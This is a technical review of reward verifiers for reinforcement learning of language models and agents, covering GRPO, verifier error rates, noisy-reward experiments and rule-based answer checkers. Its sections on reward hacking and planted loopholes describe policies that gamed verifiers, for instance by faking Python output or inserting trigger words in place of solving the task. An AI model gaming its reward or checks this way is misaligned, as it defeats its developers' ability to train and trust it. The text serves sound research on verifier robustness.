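# Reward verification for language-model agents: why rule-based checks and fixed judges work only in narrow domains

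## What a reward verifier does and why agents are hard to verify

Reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts at a task and slightly adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models apply it after a longer first phase in which the model learns to predict text. They use it to improve mathematical reasoning and programming, and to train agents, which are systems that work on a task over many steps by running commands, clicking through web pages or calling other software.

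A *verifier* turns an attempt into a score. It can be a few lines of code that compare a number with an answer key, a suite of software tests, a second language model, or a person. The score is called the *reward*, and the model being trained is the *policy*. An agent's *trajectory* is the full record of its attempt, including everything it observed, did and finally produced. Rewards are often binary, with 1 for an attempt the verifier accepts and 0 for one it rejects.

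During this phase, the policy learns what its developers want almost entirely through the verifier. It gets better at whatever the verifier accepts, which matches the intended task only to the extent that the verifier can tell success from failure. This is easy for a sum with one right answer, but much harder for an agent that has spent two hundred clicks trying to book a flight.

### The training loop

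Much of the research on verifiers trains models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to save computation. Earlier methods needed a second model, about as large as the policy, to estimate how well an attempt should score. GRPO drops that model and compares attempts at the same task with each other.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break a round of GRPO into four steps. The policy produces a group of attempts at one task. The verifier scores each of them. A normalisation step turns each score into an *advantage*, which measures how far the attempt stands above or below its group:

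advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Finally an update raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, more strongly the larger the advantage. (The full method also limits how far a single update can go and penalises drift away from an earlier copy of the model.)

If the verifier accepts one attempt in a group of eight, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.33. The accepted attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each of the other seven gets about −0.38. These figures use the population standard deviation; the sample version would give +2.47 and −0.35. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on an alternative to GRPO's loss function, lists the choice of standard deviation, the group size and the variety of rewards in the group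 among the things that affect the estimate.

Suppose the one accepted attempt was in fact a failure. It still gets +2.65, and if one of the seven rejected attempts was a real success, that attempt still gets −0.38 like the rest. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors in *Checking the Checkers* and made the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including what it accepts by mistake.

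An accepted attempt gets a larger advantage when acceptance is rarer in its group. With four of eight attempts accepted, each accepted attempt gets +1 and each rejected one gets −1. A lone acceptance in a group of 16 gets +3.87. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions that nearly all attempts get right or nearly all get wrong. On a hard task, where real successes are scarce, a mistaken acceptance may be the only one in its group, and it then gets the largest advantage the method can give. When every attempt in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that task.

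The loop can work very well with a good verifier. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a model called R1-Zero on mathematics, programming and logic using only rule-based rewards. A program compared the final answer with a key or ran the code against test cases, and outputs in the required format earned a further reward. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company kept learned reward models out of this training because it had seen policies exploit them, and because retraining them takes a lot of computation. When it trained R1-Zero's successor, it used such models for general requests, which have no answer key, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. It found that more steps with these models could lead to *reward hacking*, in which the policy raises its reward without doing the intended task.

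### Errors, and when they matter

A *false positive* is a failed attempt that the verifier accepts, and a *false negative* is a successful attempt that it rejects. The false positive rate is the share of failed attempts that the verifier accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of successful attempts that it rejects. Youden's index, J, is one minus the sum of these two rates.

Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of failures and rejects 30% of successes. A success then receives an average reward of 0.7 and a failure 0.2. J is the difference, 0.5. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes the 0.2 that both receive, so training can use only the difference. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. If J is 0, successes and failures receive the same average reward, so the reward carries no information about success. If J is negative, failures receive more on average than successes.

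Rad and colleagues derive that the expected gap in advantage between a success and a failure is J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. If half of all attempts succeed, the verifier in the example produces a gap of about 1.0, compared with 2.0 for a perfect verifier. Training still moves the policy in the right direction, but about half as strongly.

On hard tasks, a verifier with the same J can reward more failures than successes. Suppose the policy makes 100 attempts and ten succeed. The verifier accepts seven of the successes and 18 of the 90 failures, so nearly three quarters of the attempts it rewards are failures. The policy can still learn from these rewards on average if the 18 have nothing in common, because each kind of failure then receives less than the group's mean reward and becomes rarer over many rounds. But if the 18 share a feature, such as a confident closing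 sentence that makes the verifier more likely to accept them, attempts with that feature receive more than the mean, and training consistently pushes the policy towards it.

A verifier's errors can be random or systematic. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as random if, given whether the attempt truly succeeded, it depends on neither the task nor the output. For example, a coin flip might sometimes reverse the verdict. A systematic error does depend on the task or the output, as when the verifier rejects correct answers in a certain format or accepts anything that contains a certain word. The policy can learn to avoid the format or use the word, which changes the verifier's error rates even though the verifier itself has not changed.

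Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive *exploitable* when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Loopholes that the policy never finds are harmless. But a hit rate of one in a hundred attempts can be enough for a loophole to spread, because each hit tends to land in a group of rejected attempts and therefore gets a large advantage. J, as measured before training, doesn't measure whether a false positive is exploitable, and Egashira and colleagues found that initial error rates poorly predict how training ends.

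A *specification error* is a different kind of fault, in which the verifier correctly carries out the wrong check, so making it more accurate doesn't help. Gupta and Joshi give the example of Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Lean can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement captures the problem somebody meant to pose.

### From an answer to a trajectory

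For a mathematics problem, the verifier needs one string from the end of the output. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), where the policy operates a computer, the verifier receives a goal in ordinary language, such as booking the cheapest available flight from Seattle to Boston on 3 June, and a trajectory of alternating screenshots and actions. The trajectory runs s0, a1, s1, a2 and so on up to sT, where T can be a handful of steps or several hundred. The verifier has to return a verdict based on the goal and the whole sequence.

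Agent tasks often have no single correct answer to check against. Success depends on the state the agent leaves in an application, such as a row in an airline's database, the contents of a file, or a setting. The agent's final message that it has booked the flight is only a claim about that state. Screenshots show parts of the state, and the most important one may come from the middle of the run, when an error notice appeared for a single step. A verifier that looks only at the last few screenshots will miss it, while one that takes in every screenshot at once has to find it among hundreds.

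An agent can also complete a task correctly in several ways. For example, two fixes for the same software bug may have hardly a line in common. A check that compares the agent's steps with a reference solution would reject good work if the agent took a route that nobody foresaw.

An agent can complete the task but also do something the user didn't ask for. Rosset and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a product and also gets a warranty. Criteria written from the task alone will miss this, since nobody can list every possible extra action. Rosset and colleagues' verifier makes a separate pass over the trajectory to look for such side effects.

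An agent can fail a task because of its environment, without making a mistake. The site may require a login the agent doesn't have or show a CAPTCHA, or the restaurant may have no free table. A single score can't show both that the task failed and that the agent worked well, so Rosset and colleagues use two: an *outcome reward* for whether the user got what they wanted, and a *process reward* for how well the agent worked under the circumstances. An agent that finds the right product and then runs into a login wall gets full process credit but fails on outcome.

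A user's request may also leave it unclear whether the agent succeeded. For example, a user might ask for a table through Resy, and the agent might book it through OpenTable. Rosset and colleagues assume that the user mainly wants the table and would be flexible about the platform. That seems sensible, but someone else could build a verifier on the opposite assumption. This ambiguity is also a problem for the false-positive and false-negative rates defined above, because they presuppose a true verdict, and two careful people may disagree about what it is on tasks like this.

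### Frozen, passive, and what carries over

A verifier can be "static" in two largely unrelated ways. It is *frozen* if nobody changes it while the policy trains, and *passive* if it is given only a record, such as screenshots or source code, and cannot gather evidence itself. A judge is a language model used as a verifier, and a *static judge*, strictly speaking, is both frozen and passive. A fixed test suite is frozen, but it isn't passive if it runs the agent's program. If developers retrain a transcript-reading judge every week on the policy's latest output, the judge is still passive but no longer frozen.

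The two properties call for different remedies. If a passive judge can't see whether a button works, retraining it on more screenshots won't help much; it needs to press the button or have something else press it. If a policy has found a loophole in a frozen verifier, the developers have to change the verifier. *DeepSeekMath* raised the second problem in 2024, noting that an old reward model might not suffice for the current policy. The paper tried retraining the reward model as the policy trained, using fresh samples from the policy mixed with 10% of older data.

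A verifier that works in one place can fail on another *subject*, in another *environment*, or with a *stronger policy*. A program that checks whether two numbers are equal is little help when the answer is a paragraph of chemistry. A check that reads the database of a simulated web shop is exact there, but useless on a live site whose database outsiders can't open. Even on the same tasks, a stronger policy can produce outputs that the verifier judges less accurately. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier, working without reference answers, whose rate of correctly rejecting wrong outputs fell from 68% to 17% as the model that produced them got stronger. This was measured outside reinforcement learning, so it makes the same decline during training plausible but doesn't demonstrate it.

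### The Qwen team's claim

The stronger policy is the focus of *The Verification Horizon*, a June 2026 paper by the Alibaba team that develops the Qwen language models. The paper argues that coding agents are reversing the old intuition in computing that checking a solution is easier than finding one. Models now produce complicated candidate programs without much difficulty, and reliably checking whether such a program does what the user wanted has become harder than producing it.

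Any verifier only approximates what the user wants, and users often can't state all their expectations until they see a counterexample that reveals what they left out. As training goes on, the policy learns both to satisfy the verifier and to exploit the places where it diverges from the user's intent, which widens the gap between them.

The team then judges verifiers by scalability (can they produce as much signal as training needs?), faithfulness (how much of the user's real intent does the signal reflect?) and robustness (does the verdict stay reliable on odd inputs and as the policy gets stronger?). It argues that most existing approaches achieve two of the three. Tests are scalable and fairly robust but check only a small part of the user's intent. Model judges are scalable and faithful, but a stronger policy can exploit them. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust, but there are never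 enough of them. The team concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow", and that developers must keep rebuilding the verifier alongside the policy.

Argument alone supports less of this claim than the wording suggests. The paper cites Rice's theorem, by which no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. This rules out a perfect general checker. But the theorem was just as true when policies were weak, and it doesn't rule out verifying a particular program.

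The claim also doesn't hold for every subject. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that automate parts of science, describes areas with a built-in automatic checker, above all formal theorem proving. A proof checker is a fixed reward that stays reliable as the prover improves, apart from badly posed statements and bugs in the surrounding software. By contrast, the survey also covers ChemCrow, a chemistry agent whose developers reported that GPT-4, acting as its own evaluator, could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones. So the Qwen team's thesis is best read as applying to tasks whose success no formal criterion fully captures, which still include most of what people want agents to do.

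The Qwen team's description of current practice supports this narrower reading. It writes that, to keep evaluation automatic, researchers reword tasks to fit a verifier, discard tasks it can't check, or score only some aspects of the result, so training stays inside controlled sandboxes. Whether a frozen verifier must eventually fail even in these sandboxes is an empirical question. The Qwen team has trained coding agents by reinforcement learning under different verifiers, so Gupta and Joshi, who searched the literature up to September 2026, slightly overstate the gap when they write that training studies of agentic verification do not yet exist. However, the team ran these experiments on its own models, and it is also the group claiming that frozen verifiers eventually fail.

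### Other candidates for the bottleneck

Other problems, such as credit assignment, may limit agent training more than verification does. Credit assignment means working out which steps of a long attempt deserve the reward. With an outcome reward, GRPO gives every token of an output the same advantage. If a trajectory of two hundred actions fails because of one fatal mistake, the 199 harmless actions get the same negative advantage as the mistake. A perfect verifier of outcomes would not fix this, and the Qwen team lists credit assignment as an open problem for long tasks. Scoring each step separately is the obvious response, but it requires many more verdicts that can be wrong.

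Exploration is another. If a policy never solves a task, a perfectly correct verifier returns nothing but zeros and the policy stays where it is. In Rad and colleagues' model of GRPO, a solution that starts with zero probability keeps zero probability however long training lasts. The method can make an occasional success frequent, but it has to have the occasional success. (An unsolved task isn't always a hard one, though. A verifier that wrongly rejects every correct attempt produces the same row of zeros.)

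Training agents also requires many environments. Each training step for *DeepSeek-R1* used 32 questions with 16 attempts each, for a total of 512 outputs, mostly plain text. An agent would need 512 working copies of a website or code repository, and somebody has to build, reset and isolate each one. This difficulty is hard to separate from verification, because much of the work of building an environment can go into making the result checkable. To construct a software task, for example, the Qwen team's pipeline restores a repository to its state before a bug fix, packs it into a container, and confirms that the tests fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code.

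One way to tell these limits apart is to train the same policy twice on the same tasks, first with the ordinary verifier and then with one that is never wrong. If the second run does no better, the verifier's errors are not the problem. The experiment requires tasks for which the true verdict is always available and easy to compute, which is why Egashira and colleagues used sums of decimal numbers.

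## Training on deliberately wrong rewards

Researchers can study how a verifier's errors affect training by deliberately corrupting the reward on a task that has a reliable check. They train the policy on the corrupted reward but still use the reliable check to measure its real accuracy. Most of these experiments use arithmetic, mathematics problems and short programs.

### Random errors and the sign of J

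Rad and colleagues model the policy as a choice between kinds of solution, each with some probability, and follow the total probability p of the wrong ones. In the simplest case, with one right and one wrong kind, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where η sets the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. All the other factors are positive, so the sign of J (one minus the two error rates) decides the direction. If J is positive, p shrinks towards zero and accuracy climbs towards 100%. If J is zero, training has no direction. If J is negative, the policy gets worse until it is always wrong.

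In this model, training with a verifier whose J is 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one but reaches the same result. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate". Learning speed is only roughly proportional to J, because the verifier's errors also change σ.

They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs. They used software tests to get the true verdict on each attempt, then reversed some of the verdicts at random. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on its first try.

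| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Learning stops and reverses where the model predicts, and a J only slightly below zero destroyed nearly all of the policy's ability. The experiment doesn't confirm the model's other prediction, that noisy runs eventually catch up. None had caught up when training ended, and Rad and colleagues take no position on what would have happened later.

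Of the two verifiers with a J of 0.3, the one with false positives did worse. The paper connects this to its formulas for the last phase of training, but those formulas predict the opposite, that training converges faster when there are no false negatives.

A better explanation may be the size of J / σ at the start. A verifier that accepts 70% of failures accepts about 74% of this policy's attempts, which gives a σ of 0.44 and a J / σ of about 0.7. A verifier that rejects 70% of successes accepts under 4% of attempts, so σ is 0.19 and J / σ is about 1.6. (Groups of only eight attempts narrow this difference but don't reverse it.)

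### Single attempts and whole groups

Reversing a random share f of all verdicts leaves a J of 1 − 2f, which is 0.2 at 40% and 0 at 50%. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems using PPO, a predecessor of GRPO. They reversed the rewards for every attempt at a randomly chosen share of the questions. With rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with a peak of 75.85% with correct rewards. Training failed when they reversed the rewards on 50% of the questions.

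Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for whole questions because they expected reversals of single attempts to do little more than slow training down. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) found the opposite with GRPO. They trained on 374 short Python problems with three tests each and scored the policy mainly by the share of tests it passed. Reversing the rewards for 10% of whole groups, each containing all the attempts at one problem, lowered the best score by 0.9 points for Qwen3 8B and 0.5 points for GLM4 9B. Reversing 10% of single attempts, or of single test results, lowered it by 3.0 to 4.6 points. Most single-reversal settings had only one or two runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

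GRPO's normalisation can explain the difference. Reversing all the rewards in a group reverses the sign of every advantage, so reversing a fraction f of groups shrinks the average update by the factor 1 − 2f but keeps its direction. If all eight attempts in a group failed, reversing the whole group gives eight equal rewards, and the advantages stay at zero. But if each of the eight verdicts independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 57% chance that at least one failed attempt gets a reward and therefore a large advantage. These mistakes don't systematically reward any particular behaviour and average out in the long run, but they make each update much noisier.

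Reversing every reward in up to 20% of groups kept Qwen3 8B's average score late in training within one point of the clean run. The score was about two points lower at 30% and substantially lower at 40%. Plesner and colleagues warn that the uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

### When random errors lower the final result

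Some models tolerate random reward errors better than others. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiments when 30% of questions had reversed rewards. J was still 0.4, so learning should have slowed, not collapsed. Lv and colleagues attribute Llama's poor tolerance to weaker reasoning before training and limit their claim to models that already reason well.

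The harm from wrong rewards also depends on the training recipe. *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri et al., 2026) reversed individual verdicts at random, and Gupta and Joshi put the resulting losses at 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study trained for a fixed number of passes over the data, penalised drift from the starting model, and left out GRPO's limit on the size of an update. Restoring the limit in a short test recovered about six points.

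Rad and colleagues' own equations allow for a lasting loss of accuracy when training includes a drift penalty, which pulls the model back toward its starting point. Training then settles at an intermediate accuracy where this pull balances the reward. That accuracy is lower when J is lower, and more training would not close the gap. "Rate, not fate" therefore holds only without the penalty, and they ran their experiment without it.

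If the error rates are known, developers can correct for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, subtract the false positive rate from each reward and divide by J, which is 1 minus the two error rates. With 20% false positives and 30% false negatives, an accepted attempt gets a reward of 1.6 and a rejected one gets −0.4. Successful attempts then average 1 and failed ones average 0, as with a perfect verifier. Developers have to leave out GRPO's usual normalisation, which would cancel the correction.

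Cai and colleagues also give a version that needs only the false negative rate, which they estimate during training by having a small model recheck a sample of rejected answers. Both versions performed close to noise-free training when the errors were artificial. Gupta and Joshi report that, with real verifiers, the gain over an uncorrected rule was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

### Planted loopholes

Egashira and colleagues planted errors that a policy could learn to trigger. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps on problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The models began at roughly 20% accuracy and reached 85.6% and 93.5%, respectively, with a perfect verifier.

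One corrupted verifier accepted every correct answer and also any output containing the word "python". Qwen's accuracy fell to 0.6% and OLMo's to 2.0%. The policies learned to write Python-like code and make up its output instead of doing the arithmetic, when they could have just added the word to a normal solution.

Another verifier accepted any output containing "Certainly". The policies learned to open with the word and then mostly worked through the problem properly, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3% for Qwen and 54.3% for OLMo. Accuracy stopped rising because nearly every output earned a reward, which left no differences in reward within a group to learn from. Accepting answers within 10% of the right one had a similar effect, with final accuracies of 69.2% for Qwen and 54.3% for OLMo.

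J can't explain the collapse. The "python" verifier never rejected a correct answer, so J could not fall below zero, and Rad and colleagues' model would predict a standstill at worst. But that model assumes that every failure is equally likely to be accepted, whereas this verifier rewarded every failure that contained the keyword and no others.

To explain why one keyword is worse than another, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's *conditional advantage*. They take the outputs that contain the trigger and average the advantages that a perfect verifier would have given them. A positive value means that outputs with the trigger are right more often than the rest. They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-token phrase as the loophole. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

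| Phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

"Reason step by" comes from the prompt's instructions, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was about as strongly associated with failure as "Reason step by" but less than half as common, and it became less common as correct answers spread. Phrases that tend to accompany correct work spread even if they start out rare, and they lead to a plateau.

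Rad and colleagues' model may explain why the starting frequency matters. In the model, the kind of correct solution that is most probable at the start crowds out the other kinds. If loopholes compete with correct solutions in the same way, a loophole that is rare at the start would be crowded out too. This is an extrapolation, because the model doesn't cover loopholes.

When the "python" loophole was rewarded only half the time, the policy no longer exploited it, and training was close to normal. Gupta and Joshi say the trigger's conditional advantage was then too low. That doesn't fit the definition of conditional advantage, which uses only the true verdicts and so doesn't depend on how often the loophole is rewarded. A simpler explanation is that the average reward was now 0.5 for fake code and 1 for a correct sum. When the loophole was rewarded 80% of the time, this gap was smaller, and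 Qwen began to collapse but started recovering after about 100 steps.

Initial error rates predicted these outcomes poorly. Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer and restricted it to one side. This reduced its initial errors but made the result worse, especially for OLMo, probably because it pushed the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote "python" during training, so the loophole that ruined the other two models didn't affect it.

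Systematic false negatives did much less damage. One verifier rejected every answer in English, and at first the models wrote almost all their answers in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words, which somehow confused the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

Egashira and colleagues also tried switching back to the perfect verifier at intervals. Using it on every tenth step was mostly enough to make improvement slower instead of letting it plateau, but they had to use it on every second step to prevent the "python" collapse. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct work.

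### Good enough or destructive?

These results are part of a dispute about how much verifier quality matters. Plesner and colleagues' title suggests that a verifier need not be highly accurate, but their text cautions that the experiments establish no general threshold for how much verifier error is tolerable. Lv and colleagues support the same side with evidence from open-ended questions. A learned reward model that was 75% accurate produced a policy almost as good as the one produced by an 85% accurate model, but a 65% accurate model produced a clearly worse policy.

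Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* argues the opposite. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual name for this kind of training. The paper disputes earlier work in which training on answers described as "100% incorrect" lowered performance by only 5%.

Zhu and Kang (2026) also call noisy data destructive. They replaced correct reference answers with a model's own wrong answers. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the average loss over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 1.5 points with 10% wrong references to 9.8 points with 100%. Zhu and Kang also found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct, so a policy can still learn something from a dataset labelled as entirely wrong.

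Unlike a random reversal, a wrong reference makes the verifier reject every correct answer to a question each time it comes up, and reward one particular mistake. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that a reference affects training only if the policy can produce an answer that matches it. If the reference is nonsensical, every answer gets zero reward and the policy learns nothing. Training does reinforce a reference that is a common mistake, and a model's own errors are the mistakes such a policy is likely to make. Cai and colleagues' second correction failed on these references even when Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rates.

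Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find an error and repeat it. Random errors mostly slow learning. Systematic errors lower accuracy gradually or do limited damage if the policy can't trigger them, but those it can exploit can stop learning or undo it. This distinction settles most of the dispute, since the two sides had largely tested different kinds of error. It doesn't explain why Llama collapsed under random reversals or why the losses reported by El Mansouri and colleagues varied so much between models.

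The conclusion is also hard to use in advance. If the only evidence that an error is exploitable is that a policy exploited it, the theory can explain failures only after they happen. Conditional advantage and starting frequency help because researchers can measure both before training. But to do so, they must already know the trigger and have true verdicts for a large sample of outputs, and a developer with an unfamiliar verifier usually has neither.

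Plesner and colleagues tested more natural errors by replacing the software tests with a language model that read the code and predicted which tests would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, compared with 0.900 with the real tests. The smaller judge may have had a higher error rate or more exploitable errors, but the experiment can't separate the two with only one run each.

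### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2026), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards have nothing to do with correctness, so J is zero and the policy should learn nothing from them. According to Gupta and Joshi, models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse when trained the same way, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

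Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to GRPO's limit on the size of each update, which they argue has the side effect of reinforcing what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math already tends to reason in a code-like style that works well on these problems, so reinforcing that tendency raises accuracy even when the rewards carry no information.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains from wrong rewards to contamination, meaning that the test problems were in its training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. When the Qwen model was trained on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards improved it steadily, random ones produced at most small and unstable gains, and reversed ones quickly made its performance collapse.

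Chen and colleagues (2026) reject the first explanation because they calculate that the side effect of the update limit is too small to matter. They also report gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family, which contamination of Qwen's training data wouldn't explain. They attribute the gains to the strength of the model. The three studies used different prompts, models and update limits, so the mechanism remains unsettled. The arithmetic experiment is still good evidence that random rewards don't teach a policy to solve unfamiliar problems.

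Lv and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B with a reward of 0.025 each time it used one of 40 stock phrases, such as "First I need to", up to a total of 1. The reward did not depend on the model's answers. Accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21%, close to the 75.85% from correct rewards, then declined because the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space to give an answer.

Lv and colleagues conclude that the training brought out abilities the model already had. If so, a small drop in performance with 40% of rewards reversed may partly be due to the task depending little on the rewards. This doubt applies less to Egashira and colleagues' sums, which were newly generated, and to Rad and colleagues' programs, where performance barely changed when J was zero.

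### Mostly Qwen and mostly mathematics

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Most of the tasks are mathematical, and few of the policies have more than 32 billion parameters. The dependence on Qwen is a particular weakness because other model families behaved differently when researchers tested them. Llama, for example, collapsed at 30% and responded only slightly to random rewards.

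Few training studies involve agents, and none of the experiments above do. The planted loopholes were also simple, consisting of one word or one kind of near miss, and the true verdict was always available. An agent can try many more actions to find a loophole, which probably makes exploitation easier. But having more actions could also make a given loophole rarer at the start of training, and in the experiments with sums, rare triggers associated with failure disappeared.

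## Matching answers to a reference by rule

The usual verifier for a problem with one short answer is an answer checker. This program uses fixed rules to decide whether the policy's final answer equals the *reference*, the trusted answer stored with the problem, and does not check the reasoning.

The checker first extracts the answer. The prompt includes an instruction for the policy to put its final answer in a box, using a command from LaTeX (the standard typesetting language for mathematics), and the checker takes the contents of the last box. It then normalises the answer by removing spaces, dollar signs and other formatting. Finally, it tests whether the answer and the reference are equivalent by comparing them as strings, comparing them as numbers within some tolerance, or using symbolic algebra to see whether their difference simplifies to zero. Some checkers try all three methods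 in turn.

Cai and colleagues give an example of a correct answer that string comparison rejects. Each of seven islands has treasure with probability 1/5, and the task is to find the probability that exactly four of them do. The reference answer is the fraction 448/15625, which comes from 35 × (1/5)⁴ × (4/5)³. The policy wrote 0.028672 in its box. Extraction works and normalisation leaves the answer unchanged, but the two strings differ, so the policy gets no reward. A numerical comparison accepts the answer because 448/15625 equals exactly 0.028672.

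The numerical test can make a checker accept wrong answers, because it needs a tolerance to handle numbers such as 1/3 that have no exact decimal form. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) examined a checker that allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the reference was 10,000 or more. Counting problems often have large whole-number answers, and off-by-one mistakes are common in them. A policy could therefore learn to make these mistakes, although Xin didn't train one to test this.

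### How often correct answers fail

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used checkers on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong open model. The problems came from four mathematical training sets and one set of general questions in fields such as physics and finance. The study treated the verdicts of OpenAI's GPT-4o as correct, and on a sample of 1,000 they closely matched those of two human annotators.

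| Checker | Average recall, mathematics | Recall, hardest mathematics set | Recall, general science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face Math-Verify | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

*Recall* is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, or one minus the false negative rate. *Precision*, the share of accepted answers that are correct, was at least 0.99 in mathematics and 0.98 in general science. So these checkers almost never reward a wrong answer, but they reject a fair number of correct ones. Verl's checker does worst because it mostly compares strings, while the other two can interpret LaTeX. One rejected answer gave an angle as 45° where the reference had π/4, and another wrote out n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 where the reference used the symbol for "n choose 4".

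Recall was lower for stronger models. Huang and colleagues explain that only these models solve the complicated problems, whose answers are harder to match. A policy that improves during training may therefore receive more false negatives, but the researchers compared different models, not stages of one training run.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report a much larger figure in *TinyV*. They had two language models recheck 226,000 answers that a checker called Prime Verifier had rejected. Both models called 38.5% of the answers correct, and a manual review of 200 of these found only one mistake.

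Cai and colleagues and Xin both call this 38% a false negative rate, but it is a share of the rejected answers, not of the correct ones. Xu and colleagues generated four answers to each of more than 250,000 problems, or about a million answers. If the checker accepted nearly all the others, the 87,000 wrongly rejected answers make up about 10% of the correct ones, which is close to what Huang and colleagues found in mathematics. The 10% would be higher if many answers had no box, since Xu and colleagues left those out.

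The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the reference. Formatting came next, followed by differences in notation, such as when one used an interval and the other an inequality.

Xin measured false negatives without asking a model or a person for the true verdict. The method rewrites a reference answer in ways that can't change its meaning, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal. If a checker rejects the rewrite, that is certainly a false negative. Four checker configurations accepted 53.8%, 79.9%, 87.3% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were meant to handle. The two lowest figures came from the same library, Math-Verify, under two extraction settings that disagreed on half of the rewrites. A reported accuracy therefore means little unless the paper also reports its checker's configuration.

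Xin attributes 93% of the failures of Math-Verify's LaTeX setting to whitespace and punctuation, and concludes that most of the problem is trivial to fix. That share is high partly because about half of the rewrites tested changed whitespace or punctuation. The setting rejected 37% of those rewrites and 38% of the rewrites of sets, which were far fewer. How often these variants occur in real answers depends on the policy, and in Xu and colleagues' sample of real answers, formatting was the second most common cause of failure, after language.

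### Rules and a model on the same answers

Cai and colleagues used a rule-based checker and a language model to grade the same 500 answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the MATH-500 problems. The rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none, while the language model wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168.

These errors are 10.4% of all 500 answers for the rule, and 16.2% and 33.6% for the model. J can't be calculated from these percentages because it uses separate error rates for correct and wrong answers. If 200 of the answers were correct, the rule's false negative rate would be 26%, and if 300 were, it would be 17%.

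The counts do limit the model's J, however. J is highest if about 205 answers are correct, which gives a false negative rate of 40%, a false positive rate of 57% and a J just under 0.04. The model's verdicts on these answers therefore contained almost no information about correctness. This fits the training results. When Cai and colleagues trained the same policy on a model's verdicts alone, it averaged 29.6% over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 41.1% with the rule and 25.2% before training.

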